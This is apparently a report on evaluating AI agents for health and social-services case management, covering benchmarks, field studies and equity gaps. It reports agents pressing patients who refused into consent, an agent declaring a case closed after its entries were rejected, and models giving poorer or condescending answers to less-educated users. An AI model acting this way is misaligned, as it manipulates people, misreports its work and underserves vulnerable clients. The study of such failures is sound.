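The first agent has a perfect success rate but leaves 40 people without something they were entitled to. The second gets the most denials reversed but files 150 appeals that had no chance. Which of the other two agents is better depends on how much an unfounded appeal burdens the office and the client, who may wait months for an answer.

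Evaluators should leave out denials that a client chose not to contest, and record how long each reversal took, since approval for a scan helps less after a tumour has grown for four months. Requests for exceptions need a separate count, because a fund that enforces its once-a-year rule hasn't wrongly denied anything. Evaluators can still record how often the agent asked for an exception and how often the fund agreed.

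The same measures can also expose a conflict of interest. Evaluators could test an insurer's agent and an independent charity's agent on similar denials. If the insurer's agent attempted 30% of the valid challenges and the charity's attempted 80%, clients would have good reason to take their appeals to the charity.

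## Refusal, consent and handing a case to a person

A client can turn down help that she qualifies for, and a case manager has to accept her decision even when the help would do her good. In χ-Bench's care-management tasks, AI agents often didn't accept a refusal. In 337 failed attempts, the agent kept reframing a care programme until a simulated patient who had refused it agreed, which Chen and colleagues call "illegitimate consent".

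### When the patient says no and the agent keeps asking

These 337 attempts make up 5.7% of all failures in the benchmark, but most failures involved insurance paperwork, where there is nobody to enrol. Agents failed 2,103 of their 2,250 care-management attempts, and illegitimate consent accounts for 16.0% of those failures. The definition concerns patients who refuse at first, as 15 of the 25 do. Agents made 1,350 attempts with those patients and passed only 60. If all 337 cases came from these attempts, agents pressed the patient into agreeing in a quarter of them.

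Chen and colleagues apply the label when the patient explicitly says yes in the transcript, but only after "concern-mining", in which the agent either keeps changing its description of the programme until she relents or treats her reluctance as a hesitation to resolve. They call it consent fabrication when the agent records consent but the patient never said yes. This is much rarer, since fabrications of every kind account for only 38 care-management failures.

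Arun Desai, one of the invented patients, has kidney failure and diabetes. He told an agent running GPT-5.4 that he was doing fine with his routine and that every programme adds paperwork. The agent asked whether he would like to decline, but then offered a customised programme and schedule and took him through the consent process. He gave in, and the agent recorded his consent. Under the benchmark's handbook, an agent may clarify a few facts after a refusal, but if the patient still says no, it must close the enrolment and tell them how to come back.

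The count is approximate because a language model summarised the failed attempts and a program sorted many of them by the wording of the summaries. Each failure also has only one main label, so an agent that pressed a patient and then ran out of time may appear as a timeout.

A test that scored only enrolment would count all 337 as successes. Together with the 60 genuine passes, they would raise the success rate with refusing patients from 4.4% to at least 29.4%. Developers who trained an agent on that score would teach it to press refusing patients until they give in.

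χ-Bench avoids this mistake but makes another. An agent that accepts a refusal fails too, because Chen and colleagues want to know whether it can turn a refusal into agreement by engaging the patient well. If the agent had followed the handbook and let Desai go, it would still have failed the task. An agent trained on these cases could learn that no patient ever really means no.

It is still worth testing what happens after a refusal. Another simulated patient, Ms. Coleman, who has heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, refused because she was tired of outreach calls. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 assured her that it would not contact her daughter and was open about what the programme couldn't guarantee. She enrolled, and then disclosed that she took her blood thinner only every other day because of the cost. An agent that ended the call when she first refused would have missed this.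 The healthcare worker who tried some of the tasks also enrolled at least two of three patients who initially refused.

The difference between the two calls is small, since both agents carried on after a refusal. Coleman's agent corrected her fears about the programme, while Desai's kept changing the offer. Developers could test this distinction by adding patients whose refusal is final and crediting the agent for accepting it. These patients should sound much like the others at first, so that the agent has to listen to tell them apart.

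The simulated patients also need to object when an agent keeps asking after they refuse. Leila Khalil, a 76-year-old with post-traumatic stress disorder, agrees only if the agent does five things, such as checking that she can talk privately. She won't consent on that call if the agent makes any of seven mistakes, such as pressuring her to involve her daughter or taking "I can listen" as a yes, but simply asking again after she refuses isn't one of them.

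### What the profession requires of a case manager

The Case Management Society of America (CMSA) publishes standards of practice for US case managers, last revised in 2022. Carolina Complete Health's *Case Management Standards of Practice* (2022), an insurer's summary for its network, calls for consent before services start and for case managers to promote the client's self-determination, informed and shared decision-making, and autonomy. NASW, the US social workers' association, treats assessment as an ongoing process in which clients help make the decisions. Consent at the start therefore doesn't cover everything that follows. χ-Bench reflects this well, because Khalil's consent to enrol doesn't cover questions about trauma or suicide. The agent has to explain why it is asking about each sensitive topic and tell her that she can skip it.

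Suppose the client with the lung scan decides not to have the second test. A case manager would check that she understands what the test is for and what could happen without it, and ask whether something practical, such as the journey, is behind her decision. If she still says no, the case manager records that and asks for permission to call again. Refusing the test doesn't mean that the client has refused help with her electricity bill, and the case manager shouldn't make that help depend on her having the test.

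Confidentiality limits whom the case manager can tell. The electricity fund may need to know the client's income, but not about her lung. Danger is the main exception. US health privacy law lets health professionals share information without permission to prevent a serious and imminent threat to the client or someone else, and state laws determine when they must act. Many health professionals are also legally required to report suspected child abuse. A client should know about these exceptions before she answers a sensitive question, because she can't take the answer back.

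An AI agent can follow the same rules, but it holds no licence and can't be held accountable for a decision. In *Mental Health and AI in Case Management*, an article in CMSA's magazine, Fink-Samnick (2026) asks who is accountable when an AI-supported decision affects whether someone lives or dies. Fink-Samnick's main concern is whether an AI recommendation should define a patient's treatment, and she warns case managers to separate what AI can do from what the evidence shows it can do safely. This advice is sensible but doesn't settle which decisions an agent may take alone. The American Case Management Association (ACMA) asks for clear decision rights, escalation routes, and a clinician's sign-off where patient safety is involved. An organisation would have to write these down before an agent started taking calls.

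### Judging progress in a long case

Some decisions are hard to write rules for because they depend on how months of events fit together. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. They wanted to see whether language models could track a family's progress through the notes that caseworkers write after each visit, call or email.

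The data covered 720 families and 52,748 notes from January 2022 to June 2025. Most families also had a service plan listing broad objectives and concrete activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. Moon and colleagues used a topic model, a program that groups texts by meaning, to find 60 topics in the notes. They and the agency's staff combined these into ten themes, including health, custody and housing.

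They then chose 100 cases, 25 from each of four bands of case length. Llama 3.1, a small model, summarised each note and marked whether it showed work or progress on a planned activity. The model ran on local computers to protect the families' privacy. A researcher read and labelled the same 6,031 notes, consulting two colleagues from the agency about unclear ones.

| Length of case | Agreement with the researcher | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
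|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Chance agreement in the 233–387 day band works out to about 54% from the figures, so 72.7% is less impressive than it looks. Based on the error rates, about a third of the notes the model marked as relevant in the longest cases were irrelevant. A supervisor who relied on those marks could believe that a family was working through its plan when the notes were about something else.

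Some errors came from the model's lack of context. If a plan called for a "safety plan", the model tended to count any note about safety. The researchers had removed names, so the model often couldn't tell which parent had done something. It also missed a note about a mother in hospital under a "Form 1", which Ontario caseworkers would recognise as a psychiatric assessment order. Moon and colleagues used only this small 2024 model for the final analysis, and today's best models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

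A better model wouldn't settle all the disagreements, because the agency's own staff could disagree. One plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator, but the parents were so often in conflict that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them herself. A manager might not count this as progress on the plan, since mediation isn't the caseworker's job, but a frontline worker might.

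Plans also go out of date. A plan might aim for better contact between a parent and child, and then the parent is placed under house arrest and can't visit. In the longest cases, the share of notes relevant to the plan fell in the second half as new problems took priority. An agent that measured progress only against the written goals would miss the problems that now mattered most.

The language model was more useful for tracing themes. In the longest cases, it showed that notes on health, conflict and legal trouble moved away from the planned activities over time. Moon and colleagues only spot-checked these theme labels, so the labels are less certain than the table's figures. But the agency's staff suggested using the model to prompt a worker to revisit the plan when the notes drift from it, which doesn't require the model to judge progress.

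### What should trigger a handover

A plan that no longer fits is one of several reasons to pass a case to a human worker. The table illustrates these reasons with invented examples about the client with the lung scan.

| Trigger | Example | What the worker needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Possible danger | She says there is no point in going on | Her exact words, where she is and a number that works |
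| A refusal with serious consequences | She cancels the scan and won't rebook | What she knows about the scan, and her reason if she gave one |
| A question for a professional | She asks whether the scan can wait three months | The question, the first scan's report and the appointment date |
| A task that the agent can't finish | The fund's website keeps rejecting her form | What the system has saved, and the deadline |
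| A plan that no longer fits | She loses her home | The old plan and what has changed |
| A request for a person | She asks to speak to someone | A short summary, so that she needn't start again |

Every handover should also state what the client has agreed to, what she has refused and whom the worker may tell. Without this, the worker might offer her the same ride she turned down yesterday, or leave a message about her scan with a relative who doesn't know about it. The agent should separate what the client said ("has no car") from what it inferred ("probably can't get to the hospital"), because the worker would need to ask different questions about each.

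χ-Bench tests a small part of this. Its judge checks whether an agent recognised warning signs in care management and routed them correctly, but no person receives the case. The benchmark also shows what can happen without a handover. The agent that declared a case closed after the system had rejected its entries was working for a 79-year-old woman with depression and a substance use disorder, whose referral also mentioned the loss of her housing. Chen and colleagues conclude that it could have reported the fault and escalated. If a real agent did the same, her case manager might think that she already had a plan.

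### Handing over too late, or handing over everything

An agent can fail by keeping an urgent case too long, or by passing on so many cases that workers can't find the urgent ones. In an invented example, a service has 1,000 clients a month, of whom 20 urgently need a person. Each handover costs $20 of a worker's time, and each urgent client reached late suffers $5,000 in avoidable harm. Workers can deal with 200 handovers in time, and they take cases in random order.

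| What the agent hands over | Handovers | Urgent clients reached in time | Cost of workers' time | Cost of late help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only obvious emergencies | 30 | 10 of 20 | $600 | $50,000 | $50,600 |
| Any case with a warning sign | 150 | 18 of 20 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |

The agent that hands every case to a person never misses an urgent one, but its clients fare worst because 16 of the 20 wait in a queue. With enough staff to reach everyone in time, no urgent client would wait and the agent's total would fall to $20,000. That is still more than $13,000, but many services would pay the difference.

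If staff are available, handing over a case is worth the cost when the chance that it is urgent exceeds 0.4% ($20 / $5,000). The threshold should be higher when staff are scarce, because each unnecessary handover delays someone else, and far lower when the possible harm is death. An agent should hand over every case with any sign of suicidal intent without doing this calculation.

Unnecessary handovers also burden clients. A client may have chosen the agent so that she could ask about her bill late at night without telling a stranger. After a handover, she would have to wait until morning and explain the problem again.

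A better agent can't make up for missing staff. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports workers' allegations that fewer triage staff and more AI-powered systems have led to dangerous delays and missed diagnoses. Because the two changes happened together, the allegations don't show how much of the harm came from the AI. But patients could face the same delay whether the software missed an urgent case or flagged it when nobody was free to respond.

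### Measures for this step

Consent forms are a poor test of whether an agent respects refusals. URAC's *Case Management* (2022), a checklist from a US healthcare accreditor, tells organisations to audit a random sample of files for documented consent. Desai's file would pass because it records the consent he eventually gave, so evaluators need to read or listen to the conversation.

Evaluators should sample from all conversations, since an agent that mistakes a refusal for hesitation won't have recorded the refusal. Reviewers can then count how often the agent stopped after a clear refusal, allowing it one brief clarification of the facts. They should also call clients who said no and then yes a few days later to ask whether they still want the service. If many have changed their minds, the agent is probably pressing too hard. Counting clients who refused because of a misunderstanding that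 the agent never corrected would show whether it gives up too easily.

For urgent cases, reviewers should read both the conversations the agent kept and those it handed over. They decide which clients needed a person and how soon, without knowing what the agent did. The main measure is the share of those clients whose cases the agent handed over in time. Evaluators should also report the share of all handovers that needed a person, because an agent can score perfectly on the first measure by handing over every case.

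Evaluators should time a handover until a worker speaks to the client. Suppose reviewers find 50 urgent cases. The agent hands over 45 in time, workers open 40 of those, and 30 of those clients speak to someone before the deadline. The agent's log would show that 90% of the cases were handed over in time, but only 60% of the clients reached a person by the deadline. Evaluators can also run drills in which an actor plays a client in danger late on a Saturday night, and time how long a human takes to call back.

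## Results with real clients, and who does worse

In field studies, AI systems have shortened hospital consultations, reached patients who had missed appointments and helped caseworkers answer questions about benefit rules. Few of these studies recorded whether clients got services they would otherwise have missed. The results also come mostly from people who could use the system, so a good average can hide losses among people who couldn't.

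### A chatbot before the specialist visit

Many patients in China go to a large hospital without first seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist knows almost nothing about them when they arrive. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see the specialist. It spends about three and a half minutes asking about symptoms and medical history by voice or text, then writes a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone just before the visit.

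Between February and April 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with an assistant's help, or go without it. The analysis covers 2,069 of them and 111 specialists. The table compares people who used PreA alone with those who didn't use it. The ratings are out of five.

| Outcome | Without PreA | With PreA alone |
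|---|---|---|
| Length of the consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Satisfaction, rated by patients | 3.41 | 3.99 |
| Value of the report, rated by specialists | 1.73 | 3.69 |

Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report and 4 seconds reading each control group report. Including reading time, they saved just over a minute per patient, or about 24%. Having an assistant nearby made no measurable difference, so most participants could apparently use the chatbot alone.

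The specialists' ratings are the least informative result because the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any description of symptoms would have been more useful. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their own ratings. The shorter visits are stronger evidence, but they mainly benefit the hospital and the people still waiting. Tao and colleagues did not follow patients afterwards to see whether they got the right treatment or recovered sooner.

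The trial's evidence on who can use such a tool is more encouraging. About 15% of participants had at most a primary school education, and 37% earned less than 2,000 yuan a month. Consultations became shorter at every level of education and income. Patients, carers, community health workers and clinicians from 11 provinces helped test and refine the chatbot before the trial. But participants had to be able to communicate by mobile phone, and the trial excluded people with psychological disorders. In 22% of cases a carer took part on the patient's behalf, but that option wouldn't help a patient who has nobody to ask.

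Tao and colleagues also trained a second version on recordings of 515 local consultations. In simulated cases, it left out the diagnosis 30% of the time and copied the doctors' unfriendly tone. An organisation that trains a navigation agent on its past conversations could likewise teach the agent the shortcuts staff take with clients.

### Calls and texts about cancer screening

The Montefiore Einstein Comprehensive Cancer Center in the Bronx used an AI phone agent, MyEleanor, to call 2,400 people who had cancelled or missed a colonoscopy. The calls ran from April to December 2023 in an area where most people have low incomes, according to the center (2024). The Hospitalist reports that 1,368 people talked with the agent, and 789 of them accepted a transfer to a staff member who could rebook the appointment. A quarter of those 789 later had the colonoscopy. That is about 197 people, or about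 8% of everyone on the list.

The hospital also reported that completion among patients who had missed appointments rose from 10% to 19%. Some of that increase may well be a real effect, but the hospital compared patients before and after the calls began, without a randomised control group. The Camden trial showed how misleading such a comparison can be. Staff also did the rebooking, so the result reflects their work as well as the agent's. Transport was a problem for 38% of patients, and a new appointment date alone would not solve it.

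Bhimani, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied another phone agent, Ana, in *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities*. Several of them work for its maker, Hippocratic AI. They analysed calls to 1,878 patients of a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, in which Ana offered, in English or Spanish, to send a stool test for bowel cancer. Of the Spanish speakers on the call list, 18.2% accepted a test kit, compared with 7.1% of the English speakers.

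Part of the difference arose because more Spanish speakers answered the phone. Among people the agent reached, the shares work out to about 26% and 13%. The study is good evidence that an agent can hold this conversation in Spanish without putting people off. It doesn't show that the agent did better than a bilingual human caller, because it didn't include one. Bhimani and colleagues also had no data on how many people returned the test, which can't detect cancer unless it is returned.

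Atlantic Health, a New Jersey hospital group, had an AI agent call patients a week before their colonoscopies. Justice's *How AI clears the way for colonoscopy screening*, an article for the American Medical Association, reports that in the first 30 days, 43% of them answered and confirmed their identity, 39% confirmed the appointment, and 18% asked questions. About half of the scheduled patients got the usual reminders instead, which gave the hospital a comparison group for measuring the agent's effect. The article mentions fewer cancellations but gives no cancellation figures for either group.

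The clearest recent gain in completed tests came from automated texts, a much simpler technology. *Behaviorally Informed Text Messaging to Promote Colon Cancer Screening* (Korostoff-Larsson, King and colleagues, 2026) randomised 1,275 patients who had just received a stool test from Brooklyn clinics that serve mainly people on low incomes. One group got up to three texts in English, Spanish or Chinese, and the other was due to get one phone call from a nurse on the eighth day. After 21 days, 58.9% of the text group had completed the test, compared with 49.8% of the phone group.

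The texts could have produced this result without being more persuasive than a nurse, because more of them got through. Nurses are recorded as having spoken to 209 of the 457 people due a call, while 94.5% of the texts arrived. The clinics also scheduled three texts but only one call. The benefit was partly that tests came back sooner, since the gap between the groups shrank from 14 points after two weeks to nine after three. Even so, by using texts the clinics would get more tests back and save an estimated 18 hours of staff time a month.

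A larger but weaker study, *Chatbot Outreach in Value-Based Preventive Care* (Chacko, Jia and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It examined 50,145 overdue check-ups and tests at a New York health system from 2021 to 2023. In most areas of care, the odds that a patient completed one were 30% to 65% lower after a chatbot message than after a phone call. The exception was diabetes care in 2023, where the chatbot did better.

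That chatbot followed a fixed script, so its results are weak evidence about today's models. Staff also chose how to contact each patient based on staff capacity that year, and the groups may have differed in ways the analysis couldn't correct for. Chacko and colleagues left out failed contacts, such as those to wrong numbers, whereas the Brooklyn trial included everyone assigned to a call. A phone conversation may therefore work better once it happens, while automated messages reach more people.

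Two other results suggest moderate gains from automated contact. *Bidirectional Text Navigation (ColoPrep) Increases Colonoscopy Show Rate* reports that colonoscopy completion rose by 5.9 percentage points more at two hospitals that used two-way text messages than at a third that didn't. The estimate for Black patients was similar, at 6.3 points, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. *Automated Calls Added to SMS Reminders Reduce Missed Appointments* reports a randomised trial among patients at high risk of missing appointments. The results imply 19,000 extra completed appointments per million, an increase of 1.9 percentage points.

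### Tools for caseworkers and claimants

AI can also help clients indirectly by answering caseworkers' questions. The digital services company Nava built a chatbot that searches approved documents about programmes such as Medicaid and SNAP, explains the rules in plain language and cites its sources. Nava reports a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions based on real experiences, some with help from AI-generated responses. The chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. If the 40% is relative, a caseworker who would have answered 50 of 100 questions correctly would answer 70 with the chatbot.

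This result is useful because a wrong answer from a caseworker can stop an eligible client from applying. It is less clear whether the result carries over to ordinary work. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time. The gain also depends on the quality of the suggestions, since a busy caseworker may accept a wrong one. *LLMs in social services* (2026) uses 770 difficult multiple-choice questions to measure how a chatbot's accuracy affects that of non-profit caseworkers.

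In a randomised trial with people who decide benefits claims, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that generative AI may reduce variation between decision-makers (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Two claimants with the same facts would then be more likely to get the same answer, though that answer could be wrong. Magesh and colleagues stress that AI for legal decisions needs testing in the setting where people will use it.

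New tools are arriving before such tests. In May 2026, Anthropic and the non-profit Code for America announced the SNAP Policy Navigator, which uses federal regulations and state manuals to answer caseworkers' detailed policy questions, according to GovExec (2026). The announcement can't show whether clients' applications will go better with the tool.

In *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, Guarino describes a tool that claimants use directly. It was for Californians whose food benefits hadn't arrived because of a problem with a periodic report. They could often still file the report online, which gave them a better chance of getting the money back without a new application. The developers used AI to write the software quickly. About 1,300 people used it in a single month, but the number whose benefits were restored could be much lower.

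A chatbot can also leave a client worse informed than a plain web page would. WIC, New York's programme for pregnant women and young children, has a virtual assistant called Wanda. Nearly half of the people who used Wanda thought they were starting an application, according to Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*. A mother who believed this could wait weeks for a decision on an application she had never made, even though the chatbot's records would show a completed conversation.

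The table shows who reported each of the main results and how far along the chain from need to resolution it goes.

| System | Who reported the result | Comparison | Furthest outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreA, China | Academic, hospital and technology company researchers | Randomised | Shorter consultations and better ratings |
| Screening texts, Brooklyn | The clinics' own health system | Randomised | Completed tests |
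| Chatbot messages, New York | The health system and a university | Not randomised | Completed check-ups and tests |
| MyEleanor, the Bronx | The hospital | Before and after | Completed colonoscopies |
| Ana, Pennsylvania and Maryland | The agent's maker and the health system | English and Spanish speakers | Test kits accepted |
| Atlantic Health's agent, New Jersey | The hospital group | Control group, but no figures | Appointments confirmed |
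| Nava's caseworker chatbot | Its builder, with a summary by Digital Government Hub | Randomised | Correct answers to hypothetical questions |

Health systems that evaluate their own programmes also have an interest in good results, though usually a smaller one than a company selling the product. Only one randomised trial in the table counted completed services, and it tested three fixed text messages. No comparable trial here has tested whether conversation with a language model gets more clients to a service.

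### Poorer answers for some users

A language model may give a worse answer because of what it is told about the person asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They kept the questions the same and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. All three models tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the biography described someone who had little education or wasn't a native English speaker. The drop was largest when both were true.

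Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when the prompt included no user biography. Of its refusals to less educated users, 43.74% were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone.

People rarely describe their schooling when they ask a chatbot a question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may exaggerate the effect. But a navigation agent is closer to the experiment than an ordinary chatbot, because it may read an intake form with a client's education, first language and country of birth before it speaks to her. Developers could run the same check by giving an agent cases with identical needs but different background details and comparing the services it recommends.

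Those models are more than two years old. Newer studies give mixed results and test different things, so they don't show whether today's leading models would repeat the 2024 pattern.

| What varied | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of English in writing requests | 34 models with downloadable weights | Less fluent requests got poorer answers |
| Language of questions about Nigeria | Six frontier models and two adapted for Nigeria | Frontier models were less accurate in Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá than in English |
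| Persian or English versions of exam questions | Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | No significant difference in accuracy |
| Native or non-native English speech | Eight speech models | Six did worse with non-native speakers, mostly by a negligible amount |

The first row comes from *Lost in Translation*, in which Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency. They rated each request from one to four on qualities such as spelling, vocabulary and development of ideas, and another model rated the answers out of five. Each extra point on one of these qualities went with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, so moving from the bottom to the top of a single quality would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, using a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

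Some of that effect may arise because a request with poorly developed ideas gives the model less information, but the client gets a poorer answer either way. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but weakly organised requests tended to get weakly organised answers. That could matter if a client asks an agent to draft an appeal letter.

The Nigerian result, from *NaijaFacts* (2026), shows that the problem persisted in November 2026. Accuracy was higher in languages with more text on the web, and lowest in Yorùbá. The two models adapted for Nigeria were far weaker overall than the others, which suggests that training a model in a language doesn't teach it local facts. A navigation agent needs both, since a client may ask in Hausa about an office in a particular town.

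The exam questions, by contrast, tested electrical and computer engineering, where the facts are the same everywhere. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found that models scored between 0.2 percentage points lower and 2.5 points higher in English than in Persian. But each model got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Persian and English speakers would do about equally well on average, but two people asking the same question in different languages could get different answers.

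*RedVox* (2026) rated how safe and fair the speech models' responses were, not whether they were correct. An agent that understands an accent well enough to respond safely might still mishear a street name or the amount of a bill.

A model can also serve some clients worse by leaving things out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which models asked for restaurants might fail to suggest any in poorer areas. An agent that did the same could omit the food pantry nearest to the client. The report also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

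In tests with real people, the shop agent in the earlier simulation study also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. Given these studies, some clients probably still get poorer help from current models, but the size of the gap depends on the task and the model, so an organisation has to measure it for its own clients.

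### An average that hides a loss

Even a large gap between groups of clients may not show in the overall result. For example, a service with 1,000 clients might replace its phone line with an AI agent that most clients find easier to use but 100 struggle with.

| Clients | Number | Got help by phone | Got help with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the agent easy to use | 900 | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
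| Struggle with the agent | 100 | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| All clients | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 840 (84%) |

The service can truthfully report that overall success rose from 78% to 84%, even though half of the people in the smaller group who used to get help no longer do. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 60. The smaller group already did worse under the old system, so the gain went to the people who needed it less.

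The service would help more clients if it kept the phone line for the second group. Then 810 clients would get help through the agent and 60 by phone, or 87% in all, compared with 84% through the agent alone. A manager who sees only the rise to 84% won't know to ask whether helping 30 more people justifies the cost of the line.

The agent's own records might not show the loss at all. If 50 of the 100 give up before the agent registers a conversation, and 30 of the other 50 get help, the recorded success rate for this group would be 60%, the same as before. The overall rate would be recorded as 88% (840 of 950), because the total leaves out the people who gave up. To find them, the service has to start from a list of everyone who needed help.

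### When an agent replaces an office

In the example, the loss came from closing the phone line, not from the agent itself. An agent can be a useful addition to a service and still do harm if the organisation uses it to justify removing the staff, office or phone number that some clients depend on.

Office closures give an idea of how large such a loss can be. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied closures of local US Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%, and the decline lasted. Applications fell by only 10%, so the remaining applications succeeded about 7% less often (0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93). The closures must therefore have kept many people who would have qualified from applying or from being approved. The effect was largest for people with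 little education and moderately severe conditions.

Crowding at neighbouring offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey, which complicates the comparison with AI. If an agent answers simple questions and the staff remain, the wait for a person gets shorter, even for clients who never use the agent. Those clients wait longer if the organisation cuts staff by more than the agent reduces the work. Atlantic Health estimates that its agent cut the time staff spend managing outreach calls by 39%, and says the time goes to patients with more complex needs. Those patients would not get the extra time if the hospital cut staff hours to save wages instead.

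Arkansas shows what can happen when people must use a website to keep a benefit. In 2018, the state began requiring some adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. At first they could report only through a website, which closed every night at nine. The state added telephone reporting in December, but about 18,000 people lost their coverage before the end of the year. A federal judge stopped the policy in 2019. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers et al., 2019) estimated from a survey that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. The website was only part of the problem, because many of them were confused about the requirement or had never heard of it.

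A federal law passed in 2025 will soon impose a similar requirement nationally. Many adults who qualify for Medicaid through its expansion to people on low incomes will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, or prove that they are exempt. The rule takes effect by January 2027 unless a state obtains more time. States must use information they already hold, such as payroll records, where they can. Eligibility checks will also become more frequent.

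States are giving some of this work to AI instead of government employees, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Software that matches payroll records could spare many people from reporting anything. But an eligible person can lose benefits over a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two applications. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer quoted in the article, successfully sued Arkansas over an earlier algorithm that set how much home care Medicaid patients received. A client wrongly removed from a programme in January will need someone who can find and correct the software's error, perhaps before her next prescription runs out.

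An AI agent could help the client with the lung scan by collecting her payslips and filing the report at midnight, when the Arkansas website would have been closed. It could also tell her that someone being treated for a serious illness may qualify for an exemption. But if the state's system rejects the report and she can only object through that same system, she could lose her coverage before she finds out whether she has cancer.

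### Clients who have no navigator to lose

Comparing an agent with a skilled navigator can make the agent look worse than it is, because most clients don't have a navigator. In the Accountable Health Communities programme, only 18% of the people screened qualified for one. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes staff shortages and rising caseloads across many states, and a former caseworker who compared the job to an always-full email inbox. An agent that helps half of the people nobody would otherwise have called does a great deal of good, even if a person would have helped more of them.

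This argument is stronger for clients who speak little English. Rutgers University reports that in a review of 56 SNAP websites, only 11 had a chatbot, and only four of those supported Spanish. A current language model can converse in Spanish at any hour, which few county offices can offer in any language besides English. For a Hausa speaker, a somewhat less accurate answer in Hausa may still be better than an English leaflet. But when a decision has serious consequences, the client needs to know that the answer could be wrong and have a way to check it.

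An agent also doesn't have to depend on a smartphone or good reading skills. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* notes that even older automated phone systems have reached people with limited literacy and basic handsets, though patients worry about a loss of empathy. Some people may find a machine easier to talk to. Staff at Atlantic Health noticed that patients with embarrassing questions were more likely to ask the agent. Embarrassment is one reason clients don't mention that they can't afford a journey, so an agent could bring out needs that a human interviewer would miss.

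*How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* makes the broadest claim, that health systems can for the first time contact whole populations and adapt each conversation to the person's language and understanding. Its example of narrowing gaps between groups is the study of Ana's calls, which counted accepted test kits, not completed tests. The potential is real, since no hospital could hire enough people to make all those calls. But calling everyone is only a start, because someone still has to solve the problems the calls uncover. Among MyEleanor's patients, Spanish speakers reported nearly twice as many obstacles to a colonoscopy as other patients, according to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Virtual Patient Navigator Boosts Colonoscopy Adherence*. An agent that reaches them in Spanish will therefore find more problems per call.

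A service can automate and still let clients reach a person. *The Cuídalas program* describes a breast cancer screening service that can message up to 10,000 women within four hours. A bot books appointments for those who agree, and trained staff telephone women who can't read or can't use digital booking. In the example with 1,000 clients, a service on this model would need staff for about 100 of them. It may not know in advance which 100, but it can include a staffed phone number in every message.

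## How to evaluate an agent in this role

Evaluators can test an agent in four stages: on simulated clients, on past cases, with real clients while a worker checks its actions, and in a randomised trial. They use the first three stages to find faults and protect clients. Only a trial can show whether more people get help because of the agent, and evaluators have to count help received by a fixed date.

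Counting finished care plans, as χ-Bench's care-management tasks do, could also badly mislead evaluators. *A Randomized Controlled Trial Testing the Effects of a Social Needs Navigation* describes a Louisiana trial that assigned 473 Medicaid members with diabetes and at least one social need to six months of navigation or to usual care. In the navigated group, 91.5% had a care plan, compared with 6.7% of the others, so a test that counted plans would have rated navigation a large success. But social needs persisted in both groups, and the trial found no difference in blood sugar, quality of life or use of health care. Many blood test results were missing, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

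### What each stage permits

| Stage | What a good result permits | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Trying the agent on past cases | How many real clients would get help |
| Replay of past cases | Letting the agent make suggestions to a worker | What would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the worker |
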